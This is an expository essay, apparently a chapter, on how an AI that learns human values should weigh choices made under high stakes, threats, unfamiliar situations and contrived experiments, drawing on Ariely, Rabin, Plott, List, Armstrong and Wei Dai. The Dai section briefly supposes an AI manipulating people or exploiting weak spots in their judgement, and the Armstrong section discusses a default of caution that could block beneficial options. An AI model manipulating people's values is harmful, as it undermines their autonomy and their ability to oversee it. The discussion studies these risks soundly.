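*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) also found that very high rewards hurt performance, "with some important exceptions". In the experiment described in the working-paper version, 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games of memory, movement and puzzle-solving. Players could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees on each game, and 400 rupees was close to what the average person in rural India spent in a month.

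Players in the 4-rupee and 40-rupee groups won 35% and 37% of the money available to them, but those in the 400-rupee group won only 20%. In one puzzle, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. A quarter of the 4-rupee group and a third of the 40-rupee group finished within the two-minute limit for the full prize, but nobody in the 400-rupee group did.

The effect of higher stakes depended on the task. Ariely and colleagues gave 24 MIT students four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added to 10, and another four minutes to press two keys alternately as fast as they could. When the maximum reward for each task rose from $30 to $300, the students pressed the keys more often but found fewer pairs. Pressure can also hurt performance when the sums are small. At the University of Chicago, students earned 33 cents for each anagram they solved, and solved an average of 1.16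 out of 3 in private but 0.67 in front of other students.

The Nairobi students also had more than a month's income at stake, and they did no worse than the others. One possible reason is that they had up to 100 minutes for an experiment meant to last an hour, while the puzzle and the adding task both had tight time limits. So large rewards can make people worse at demanding tasks under time pressure, but they don't make people worse at everything.

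The players in the 400-rupee group wanted the money no less than the others did, but they failed to get it. When a choice requires skill, as when a trader has ten seconds to work out which of two deals pays more, a learner can likewise allow for the chance that the person failed to choose what they wanted. These experiments don't show that pressure changes what people want when they already understand both options.

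### Bigger stakes can change the options

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down low ones, even when researchers increase the sum considerably. Slonim and Roth raised the sum to about 62 hours' wages in Slovakia. In the Indonesian experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, it reached three times a participant's average monthly spending. As the sum grew, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage of it, while proposers offered much the same percentage.

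In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in Indian villages and varied the sum by a factor of 1,000, up to roughly a year's income. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected only 1 of 24 offers at the highest stakes, but more than a quarter when about a month's income was at stake. The experimenters had nudged proposers towards low offers to get enough of them to study, so the offers are poor evidence of how generous the proposers were.

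The responders could have changed their behaviour without making any error. Rejecting a fifth of a day's wages means giving up about an hour and a half's pay, while rejecting a fifth of a year's income means giving up ten weeks' pay. A villager may resent both offers equally and still think ten weeks' pay is too much to give up.

A learner that saw only her small-stakes rejection might conclude that she would give up ten weeks' income over an unfair split. If it saw only her acceptance, it might conclude that she doesn't mind unfairness. Together, the two choices give a rough idea of how much she would pay to avoid being treated unfairly, so the learner should count both in full.

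### Large compared with what?

The television show *Deal or No Deal* offers ordinary people far more money than most researchers can. In the Dutch version, a contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, each containing between one cent and €5 million. She then opens the others in stages, and after each stage a "banker" offers her a guaranteed sum for her briefcase. She can take the money and leave or keep playing.

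*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied 151 of the game show's contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. One Dutch contestant, Frank, saw his average remaining prize fall from about €102,000 to €2,500 when he opened the briefcase with the last big prize. He kept refusing offers until he had two briefcases left, one with €10 and the other with €10,000. The banker then offered him €6,000, almost €1,000 more than the average of the two prizes, but Frank refused and won €10.

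Other contestants also took more risks after bad luck. Dutch contestants with average luck accepted 31% of the banker's offers. Those who had lost their best prizes accepted 14%, even though their offers were more generous. Lucky contestants accepted 25%. The unlucky contestants were playing for less money, but that alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the lucky ones were playing for more and also took more risks than those with average luck.

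To isolate the effect of prize size, Post and colleagues had students play the game in front of an audience in a lecture hall. The average prize was about €40 for one group and €400 for another. Both groups stopped at round 6.9 on average and turned down nearly identical percentage offers. Players' choices seemed to depend on how the money compared with what they had come to expect.

Frank's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how he would treat €6,000 on an ordinary day. A financial assistant that treated it as strong evidence might gamble with his salary. But the size of the stakes isn't a good reason to dismiss the show's evidence altogether. Contestants had time beforehand to think about what they would do, and could consult a friend or relative during the game. Post and colleagues think contestants may have given these choices more thought than they gave their mortgages.

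### Why small bets don't scale up

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that using people's small choices to infer their attitudes to large risks gives badly wrong answers under the standard theory, in which people judge a gamble by its effect on their total wealth. A designer who relies on that theory therefore can't safely avoid extreme choices by learning from small ones.

Suppose a woman refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, and would refuse it however rich she was. Let u(w) be the value she places on having wealth w. If she refuses, the possible gain must be worth no more to her than the possible loss:

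$$u(w+110)-u(w)\le u(w)-u(w-100)$$

Her marginal utility, u′(w), is the value of one more dollar when she has w. The theory normally assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer. Each of the 110 dollars she might gain is then worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). So 110 times the first can't exceed 100 times the second:

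$$u'(w+110)\le \tfrac{10}{11}\,u'(w-100)$$

These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so with every $210 she gains, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. After ten such steps, or $2,100, an extra dollar is worth at most 0.39 of its original value, and after a hundred, or $21,000, it is worth less than 0.0001 of that value.

At that rate, even unlimited wealth would be worth little to her. The first $210 she gains is worth at most 210 dollars at their current value to her, the next $210 at most 10/11 as much, and so on, so the total never exceeds 210 × 11, or $2,310. Each dollar she loses is worth more than the last, so losing $1,680 would hurt at least as much as losing $2,400 at the current value. She should therefore refuse a coin toss that could cost her $1,680, whatever she could win. She should also take a certain $1,680 over an even chance of $1 billion.

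Many contestants on *Deal or No Deal* turned down offers worth at least 70% of an average prize of more than €100,000. Post and colleagues calculated that people with the risk attitudes estimated from one well-known laboratory experiment would generally have accepted the banker's first offer, which no contestant did. When they fitted the standard theory to people's choices, it implied starting wealth of about €75,000 for each Dutch contestant, but only €11 for students playing for small prizes. A single function for the value of wealth can't sensibly explain both sets of choices.

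The simplest of several ways out of this problem is to drop the assumption that the woman would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. But even if she would refuse it only until she was $21,000 richer, each further $1 million would still be worth no more to her than about $73 is now.

Another is to assume loss aversion. At the standard factor of 2.25, a $100 loss weighs as much as a $225 gain, so she refuses the small bet. But a $1,680 loss weighs only as much as a $3,780 gain, and she would risk that for a chance at a million. She might also judge the prize money separately from the rest of her wealth, or treat an even chance of winning as less than even.

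Finally, the designer could decide that refusing the small bet was a mistake, because $100 makes little difference over a lifetime. In that case the system should discount the everyday choice and treat the rare, large one as better evidence of how much she values wealth. Her choices alone can't establish which explanation is right. An assistant that manages her savings should protect her from small losses if she really dreads them, but if she is making a mistake, it could explain why and offer her the bet again.

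### Choices under threat

A robber points a gun at Ruth and demands $500, and she hands it over. Her choice is good evidence that she would rather lose $500 than be shot, and she would say the same on any other day. But it doesn't show that she wanted the robber to have the money or that she agreed to give it to him.

Lawyers have long recognised this distinction. The Roman jurist Paulus wrote that a man who accepts an inheritance out of fear wouldn't have wanted it if he had been free, but having been forced, he did want it. The acceptance counted as his act, but Roman law could still release him from it. In American contract law, a person can usually cancel an agreement she made because of an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative. She doesn't have to prove that she was too frightened to think, and signing may have been her most sensible option.

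Criminal law makes a similar allowance. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, duress can excuse a crime if a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted the threat. If a defendant drove a getaway car under such a threat, her choice to drive is little evidence of her attitude to bank robbery.

The main danger for a value learner is leaving out the threat. Ruth had to hand over $500 or perhaps be killed. If the data records only the transfer, the learner may conclude that she is generous to strangers. Discounting the transfer would reduce this error, but recording the gun is better, because the learner can then avoid the false conclusion and still learn that Ruth would rather lose $500 than risk death.

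Even an accurate record doesn't settle what the system should do. Suppose a woman sends most of her wages to a violent partner every month. A banking assistant might correctly infer that she prefers paying to being beaten, and automate the payments to help her. She would probably much rather be free of him. But if the assistant blocked the payments because they didn't reflect her values, it could put her in danger. It should treat the payments as her decision while the threat lasts, but not as evidence of what she would want without it.

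Ruth's decision to accept a dangerous operation when she had weeks to live is different, even though her alternative was also death. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than she would otherwise have been. The robber takes away Ruth's option of keeping both her money and her life, while the surgeon gives her an option she didn't have. Doctors routinely accept consent from dying patients, and telling those patients that their illness had made their wishes invalid would be cruel.

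The line isn't always this clear. A hungry man who takes a job in an unsafe mine has received an offer by Nozick's test, though many people would say the mine's owner is exploiting him. His choice shows that he prefers the risk to hunger. An assistant that remembered the job but not the hunger might recommend other dangerous jobs after he had enough to eat.

### Setting the weight

The standard choice model automatically gives more weight to high-stakes choices. With a 2-point gap between treatments and β at 1, Ruth's choice moved the odds to 7.4 to 1. If the rewards are ten times larger and β stays the same, her choice moves them to about 485 million to 1. Under this model, people almost never make mistakes when a lot is at stake, which is hard to believe after the results from Nairobi.

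Post and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their model fitted better when they let the size of errors grow with the spread of possible outcomes than when they assumed that errors were the same size in every decision. Under the equal-size assumption, the estimated errors were much larger in the Dutch show, where the prizes were biggest. In the logistic equation, letting errors grow this way means lowering β as the stakes rise. If β falls to a tenth of its value when the rewards rise tenfold, Ruth's choice again moves the odds to 7.4 to 1.

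That is a sensible starting point because it gives a choice no extra weight just for being important. The designer can then raise β if the stakes led the person to take her time, get advice or check that she had understood, and lower it if she had to do difficult sums against the clock or in front of a crowd. If the person was threatened, the designer should instead add the threat to the description of the options.

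If Ruth accepts the operation within a minute, her speed is a reason for caution, but she may have spent weeks thinking about the decision. The surgeon can ask her to repeat the odds in her own words, then ask for her decision again the next morning. If she still wants the operation, an AI learning her values should treat her choice as strong evidence of what she would risk to stay alive. It would be much weaker evidence of what she would risk for money, or of what she would have wanted before she was ill.

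## Do people have values about situations they have never met?

Suppose Ruth's doctor offers to treat her tumour with engineered viruses, and she refuses. She had never heard of the treatment, so her answer may not reflect a settled value. More experience might help her find out what she prefers, or her first answers might create a preference that she keeps.

### Discovered or constructed?

The economist Charles Plott thinks that people have preferences but need practice to discover them. He set out this "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On his account, people facing an unfamiliar task at first choose impulsively and inconsistently. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect what they want. A learner based on this hypothesis would discount Ruth's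 first answer and rely more on later ones.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet and then put a higher price on the second. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so familiarity with betting wasn't enough to prevent them.

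In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that the theory of rational behaviour can fail direct tests, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That may be a good enough reason to use the theory for predicting market prices, but an AI choosing Ruth's treatment needs a stronger one, because it will act on a preference she may not have.

### What practice changes

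The economist John List tested whether experience changes the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value things more once they own them. The gap in the students' prices for coffee mugs is a standard example. In a 2003 study, List gave people at a sports-card show one of two baseball souvenirs, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have wanted to swap. Professional dealers swapped about 45% of the time, but ordinary collectors only about 23%.

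List later found that experienced traders were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't deal in. Experienced traders might be people who never got attached to things, so he also gave randomly chosen people more trading experience. Their reluctance to trade fell too.

This is good evidence that practice can remove an inconsistency, but weaker evidence that the traders discovered something about themselves. They may have learned to treat everything they own as stock, a habit that suits their job. A collector who won't part with a souvenir because it's his isn't obviously further from his true values than a dealer who would. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler have argued that much of the endowment effect comes from details of the experiments, such as how the experimenter hands over the mug.

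People also have little practice at the choices where a learner most needs it. Dealers make hundreds of trades and soon learn which ones they regret, but a cancer patient chooses a treatment once or twice in her life and never finds out how the other treatment would have gone.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that the prices people will pay can seem to reflect firm tastes when they don't. They showed 55 business students wine, chocolates, computer accessories and a book. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. A random procedure could turn their answers into real purchases.

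| Average price offered | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Rare wine compared with ordinary | 1.36 times | 1.35 times |

The students with high numbers offered more than three times as much for each bottle, but both groups valued the rare wine about a third more than the ordinary one. A learner could safely conclude that students prefer the rare wine, but the offers are much weaker evidence of how many dollars either bottle was worth to them, which a shopping assistant would need.

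The same thing happened with an experience that was new to everyone. Students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, though both sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and colleagues report that the influence of the starting number didn't fade with experience, which counts against Plott's view.

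The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect. Another team found little sign of the effect in the prices people put on ordinary goods. So it would be a mistake to conclude that all prices are arbitrary.

People can even be unsure whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to attend a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if paid $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second. People were sometimes unsure whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

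The MIT Media Lab project description *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* suggests that a first decision "imprints" a preference, which then stays largely fixed. If so, someone could choose the same way under every later frame because of an accident of how the first question was asked. Goldin and Reck's method would count her as a consistent chooser and treat her choice as her true preference. An AI that introduced people to new products could also create the tastes it then measured.

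A designer can test for this by randomly varying the first question and following people as they gain experience. If their answers converge, they are probably learning something from experience, and their later answers deserve more weight. If the answers stay apart, as they did with the noise, the later ones are no better than the first.

### Armstrong's discount for extreme situations

Armstrong published a research agenda in 2019 for turning one person's conflicting preferences into a single scoring function that an AI could act on. Since behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, he looks for partial preferences in people's mental models. Each one compares imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as someone's preferences is a normative assumption.

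Each partial preference has a weight, which represents how strongly the person holds it. The AI would group similar preferences, extend each group to situations the person hasn't considered, and add them up according to their weights. It would also take account of her views about her own preferences. If she wants to be more generous, for instance, her generous preferences would count for more.

Nobody has more than a few of these comparisons in mind at once. Armstrong therefore includes the ones a person would make in response to a "one-step hypothetical", a short question about an imagined situation. The situation can be strange, such as being in space with her family, but it shouldn't need a long description, because that could change her mind. Her answer should also come from a single comparison. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example that is harder to interpret, in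 which ten firefighters could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Someone who reasons her way to an answer may draw on several preferences, and we can't tell from the answer alone how she weighed them.

Short questions can still be about heaven, hell or conscious plants. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about such extreme situations, partly because they are unfamiliar. The other reason is that a concept gets much of its meaning from the concepts that usually go with it, and in extreme situations it can occur without them. Ruth doesn't mind mowing her lawn, but she is thinking of grass that can't feel anything, so a learner could infer very little from her opinion about whether she would mind mowing conscious grass.

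Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, notes that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but object to brainwashing. No human can currently brainwash most people in ten minutes, but an AI might be able to. People's approval of short conversations would then be bad evidence that they approved of one in which an AI brainwashes them.

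Even when the features people associate with a concept no longer occur together, a learner can sometimes recover a useful preference from it. People who want "natural" products often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in new situations. If Ruth refuses the viruses because they are unnatural, an AI could ask whether she is worried about side effects or objects to genetic engineering itself. Trial results might change her mind if she is worried about side effects, but probably not if she objects to genetic engineering.

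### Low weight or high uncertainty

In a footnote, Armstrong says that a designer could reduce the weight of an unfamiliar preference or, equivalently, increase the uncertainty about it. The standard formula for combining uncertain measurements makes the connection clear. Suppose that other patients' choices lead a learner to expect that Ruth values the virus treatment m points more than surgery, with a variance of 1. (Variance measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth.) She then gives n answers that average x points, each with an error variance of v. The learner's new estimate is

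$$\frac{m+n\,x/v}{1+n/v}$$

Each of Ruth's answers has a weight of 1/v compared with the starting estimate, so making v four times larger cuts the weight to a quarter. Here are the results if her answers put the viruses 6 points below surgery.

| Ruth's answers | If other patients favour viruses by 2 points | If other patients favour surgery by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One, counted in full (v = 1) | Surgery by 2.0 | Surgery by 4.0 |
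| One, with the penalty (v = 4) | Viruses by 0.4 | Surgery by 2.8 |
| Twenty, with the penalty (v = 4) | Surgery by 4.7 | Surgery by 5.3 |

With one penalised answer, a learner that starts from the enthusiastic patients concludes that Ruth slightly favours the treatment she has just refused. Armstrong warns about this in another footnote. Plenty of data can correct a bad model, but when data are sparse and unreliable, the model's assumptions tend to decide the result. Those assumptions include its prior, which is its estimate before Ruth answered. Twenty answers nearly remove the prior's effect here, but only if their errors are independent. If Ruth has misunderstood what the viruses do, all twenty may contain the same mistake.

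The two forms of the penalty can still lead an AI to behave differently. If the designer only shrinks the weight, the AI can't distinguish a strong preference that might be mistaken from a weak one. Recording the uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask Ruth again before it acts.

The method applies the penalty even if, as Armstrong notes, the person feels completely certain. This seems reasonable for someone with a confident opinion about conscious plants. It's harder to defend for a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Armstrong lists heaven and hell as extreme situations, but the patient may have organised her life around them. A designer could avoid some of this harm by basing the penalty on how unfamiliar the situation is to the person rather than how strange it seems to the designer.

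### A rich man imagines being poor

Unfamiliar situations don't have to be exotic. Armstrong imagines a rich person, and considers three statements about what this person would want if he were poor:

- A prediction that he would put spending ahead of saving.
- His own present view that he would put saving first.
- His belief that he would ask his personal accountant for advice.

A learner can discount the last of these as a factual mistake, since poor people don't have personal accountants. The other two are harder to choose between. Suppose he asks an AI to lock away some of his money so that he can't spend it if he ever becomes poor. He supports this now, but if he does become poor, he may be furious with his earlier self.

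The rich man doesn't have the preference he would have if he were poor, and he may never have it. That makes it hard to call it his real preference, even though he would know by then what poverty is like. It could also depend on how he lost his money, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment might each leave him wanting different things. If the AI could influence which of these happened, it could also influence the preferences it would later have to satisfy.

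Armstrong doesn't choose between the two. He hopes that the complete method will give an acceptable result whichever one gets priority. That is hard to achieve when the decision is whether to lock up the money, because either choice overrides one of them. The AI could at least describe the conflict to the man while he is still rich, and suggest an arrangement he can undo.

### Staying out of ambiguous situations

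Another way to deal with unclear preferences is to avoid the situations they are about. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a race of beings designed to enjoy being slaves. Once they exist, freeing them against their will seems pointless, and changing their desires by force seems wrong. He thinks it would be better never to create them and to use robots that aren't conscious instead. Similarly, he prefers meat grown in a vat to meat from an animal bred to want to be eaten.

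Armstrong therefore proposes that when the concepts behind a strong preference no longer clearly apply, an AI should initially treat the situation as bad. The rule doesn't cover every new situation. A future with spaceships and present-day morality, for example, would be unfamiliar but not morally ambiguous. People's other preferences can outweigh the penalty, including a wish to respect whatever they conclude after reflection. Armstrong suggests that people might accept changing ideas about gender and sexuality in this way.

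He admits that this builds in a bias towards the status quo. *Toy model piece #3* shows what this could mean in a simple world with up to 100 smiling people and either art or chocolate. The default is 45 smiling people and art. One of the rules ranks worlds with art and 40 to 50 smiling people at least as high as every other world. By itself, that rule could never rank a world with 90 smiling people above one with 41 and art.

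One commenter on Armstrong's proposal argued that good statistics would produce much the same caution without a special rule. Suppose an AI compares a familiar option worth 5 points with 100 unfamiliar ones that are worth nothing. If its estimates for the unfamiliar options have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of those estimates will be about 7.5 on average. An AI that picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a worthless one 99% of the time. An AI that allowed for these errors would lower its estimates for the unfamiliar options and usually pick the familiar one. Armstrong said four years later that he agreed. But the correction only works if the AI has a reasonable idea of how large its errors are, and if there is a right answer to estimate, which there may not be yet for the willing slaves.

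Avoiding ambiguous situations can also do great harm. In a later post, Armstrong imagines a way of copying human minds into computers that would end death and perhaps most suffering, but would subtly change people's personalities or erase some of their memories. An AI that refused to consider this because it was ambiguous would leave people to die.

### The evidence a powerful AI most needs

The main objection to discounting choices in new situations is that a powerful AI will create such situations, perhaps by inventing medicines, machines and ways of living that nobody has experienced. People's opinions about these things may be unreliable, but they are the most direct evidence the AI has. If it discounts them heavily, it will fall back on opinions about ordinary life, or on its designer's assumptions, where those are least likely to apply. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*,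 argues that such changes are inevitable in general settings, and that no one can design a reward function in advance that is correct everywhere. He wants AI systems to detect unfamiliar situations and be careful in them.

A natural reply is that the AI should ask the person. In an exchange with Armstrong, another researcher suggested that it could act like a good personal assistant, describing the options and their consequences and letting her decide. If her answer depends on the order of the questions, the assistant can ask how she wants them asked. If that doesn't help, it can average her answers or pick one at random.

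This would work well for most decisions, but it depends on what the assistant tells her. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong points out that a complete list of where every atom will end up would be accurate and useless. Any summary leaves things out, so someone has to judge what matters. For example, the assistant might have to decide whether to mention the effects on insects when it isn't sure that insects can suffer. Such judgements become harder as situations become more unusual.

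The AI could also stay uncertain about what people want, and prefer actions that are acceptable under every plausible interpretation. When it finds none, it could do nothing and leave the decision to people. But sometimes doing nothing also leads to unfamiliar situations. Armstrong describes an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people use, when either design would lead to such situations.

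Moving slowly would give people time to try things on a small scale and change their minds. This will help most if Plott is right that people gradually find out what they want. If their first experiences fix their preferences instead, moving slowly will help less, and the AI should avoid giving everyone the same first experience.

Finally, the AI could follow people's own views about how their values should extend to new situations. Someone might say that she wants to treat any new kind of mind kindly until she knows whether it can suffer. This gives the AI useful guidance about minds she has never met, without requiring her to predict how she would feel about each one. Armstrong gives such views a large role but excludes some, such as a wish to believe whatever theory sounds convincing, because following that wish would let the AI talk the person into anything.

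### Can people be trusted in new environments?

All these replies depend on people to judge well once they have time and information. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts that they will. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. In an exchange headed *What does it mean for human values to be vulnerable to adversarial examples?*, Dai says our values probably "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations. Outside that region they may produce nearly random answers, which an AI shouldn't treat as what we really want.

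An AI that is trying to help could cause this kind of failure by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or come up with a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument. It could also find the cases in which people's judgement is worst by searching for whatever they say they like most. An AI that wanted to manipulate people would find this even easier, because it could check whether they had changed their minds, whereas someone defending them would have to work out which arguments were manipulative and which were just good.

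To show how little intuition may help, Dai imagines a computer game in which apparently conscious creatures have evolved by accident. Is it all right to turn the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to run it again? What if another copy is running somewhere else? Keeping every game running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere, even if it seems safe.

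Critics reply that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai agrees that reasoning and gut feeling can each catch the other's mistakes, but says both can be wrong in the same direction, as they are for many members of cults. People also disagree about which is safer. If someone's grand theory of society implies that they should kill a whole class of people, their gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them.

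Dai's argument rests mostly on an analogy, so we can't infer from it how often people's values will fail. In the poetry experiment, a small example of the problem, an irrelevant question changed whether students wanted to attend. But people have adapted to cities, contraception and air travel without their values becoming random.

One of Dai's proposals is to base an AI's goals on what people would conclude in a safe, familiar environment where nobody could manipulate them. In the meantime, the AI would learn from real people. A critic answered that people who are in a situation may understand it better than someone imagining it from safety. Defenders reply that people in the safe environment could choose to have any experience they thought they needed. Ruth's case has the same difficulty, because she was calmer before her illness but knew less about what it is like to have cancer.

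### Teaching an AI to extend values

Armstrong's later work focuses more on having the AI extend people's values than on discounting their answers. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers how an AI might carry a concept into situations where the old definition no longer works, as physicists did with mass when they adopted special relativity. By 2026 Armstrong was calling the equivalent skill for goals "value generalisation", and he argues that AI can't be reliably safe without it. People can't define "human" or "suffering" precisely enough to cover every possible future, and an AI pursuing a goal will tend to look for the odd cases where the definition fails.

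Extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts because there is less to check the result against. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned the idea of a life force based on how well each explained their observations. An AI whose goal is to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because another concept predicts the world better. It has to work out what should count as suffering in a new kind of mind, and no measurement will settle that on its own. Value generalisation therefore still needs a normative assumption about which ways of extending a value are good.

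Armstrong followed up with a plan in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (31 August 2026). The AI would first learn to recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values. It would then work out which features of the situation are relevant, reach a decision, and improve it with feedback. Armstrong describes early results as promising, but the plan is mostly a proposal. He expects that success would also make AI systems more capable.

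To illustrate what is missing, Armstrong gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of an old joke. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken as a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" whom someone was holding by the neck. Claude recognised the similarity to the story but concluded that the fellow was human, without raising the possibility that he was a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the prompt was misleading, and a single trick question is weak evidence about what AI systems can do. But a patient can ask an equally misleading question without meaning to. If Ruth asks an AI whether she should let a doctor infect her with a virus, the AI should find out that she means a cancer treatment before it counts her horror as one of her values.

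## Are contrived tasks worse evidence than everyday behaviour?

A designer who distrusts what Ruth told the university about an imaginary cancer might prefer to learn her values from her everyday behaviour, such as what she buys, reads and shares. Some well-known experiments support that preference. But everyday behaviour has faults too, and a learner that discounts contrived tasks has to rely on it more.

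### Generosity that depends on the options

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness or other people's welfare.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) changed what players could do to test how their giving should be interpreted. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share with the other player. In some versions, the dictators could also take money from the other player.

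| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | Took $1.00 |

If a student gives a dollar because she prefers that to keeping everything, a new option to take money shouldn't stop her, unless she prefers taking. List suggests that the options change what counts as decent behaviour. In the first version, an experimenter has just handed her money and asked whether she would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish thing she can do. Once she can take money, giving nothing looks fairly restrained. Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, repeated the comparison with 165 people in the dictator role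 in Botswana and also found that average giving fell significantly.

A learner that saw only the first version might conclude that people want to give money to strangers, and one that saw only the third might conclude that they want to rob them. A learner would get better evidence from all four versions together. When nobody had earned the money, at least half the dictators took $4.50 or more. After both players had spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, only 28% took anything. That difference, which comes entirely from a contrived task, is decent evidence that many people respect what others have worked for.

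### Card dealers, watched and unwatched

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, made the general case against using laboratory behaviour to measure people's values. They argued that choices in experiments depend on moral considerations, who is watching, the context, who volunteers and how much is at stake, as well as on money, and that laboratories often differ from ordinary life in these respects.

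Their best example is List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, buyers offered various prices, and dealers chose what quality of card to supply. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. Higher offers there brought little improvement in quality, unless the buyer could have the card professionally graded and might come back.

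Charitable giving also looks different in the laboratory. Levitt and List describe a study in which people who had never given to certain charities gave those charities 60% of their money during an experiment. In another study, which used a dictator game, 46% of dictators gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List mention in a footnote that data from two other teams cast doubt on the second result.

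List has since set out how being watched could produce such differences. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, gives a model in which each action has a financial payoff and a moral one, which includes how the action looks to others. If G is the financial payoff, M the moral payoff and w the weight on the moral one, the action's total value is

$$(1-w)\,G+w\,M$$

The weight w on the moral payoff rises when people know that someone is studying them. Suppose keeping $5 has a financial payoff of 5 and a moral payoff of 0, while giving $2 away has a financial payoff of 3 and a moral payoff of 4. If w is 0.1 when a person is alone, keeping the money is worth 4.5 and giving is worth 3.1, so she keeps it. If w rises to 0.4 when a researcher is present, keeping is worth 3.0 and giving is worth 3.4, so she gives $2 away.

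In List's model, the difference between a laboratory result and behaviour in a market has four parts. The participants may be different people, the task may be artificial, the participants know about the study, and they chose to take part. Researchers can remove these in stages by recruiting real dealers, then having them trade real goods, and finally observing them without their knowledge, which also means they don't choose to take part.

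List compares every design with what people do in the market when they don't know they are being studied. That comparison makes sense for a government that wants to predict how much people will give to charity if it cuts their taxes. But a value learner can't assume that unwatched behaviour is closer to what someone values. A dealer who passes off a worn card as a better one to a customer who can't tell the difference may be showing what he really cares about. Or he may be ashamed of it, and being in the laboratory may have reminded him of how he thinks he should treat people. The model fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

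### Direction and size

The economist Colin Camerer replied at length to Levitt and List. According to Kessler and Vesterlund's *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015), he argued that the features on their list affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change most of them when it matters. Camerer saw no evidence that laboratory results fail to carry over when an experiment is designed to resemble a particular setting. He also argued that many experiments don't need to carry over to any particular setting, because their purpose is to find general principles.

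In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List argued that strong conclusions either way would require more experiments that connect the laboratory to natural settings.

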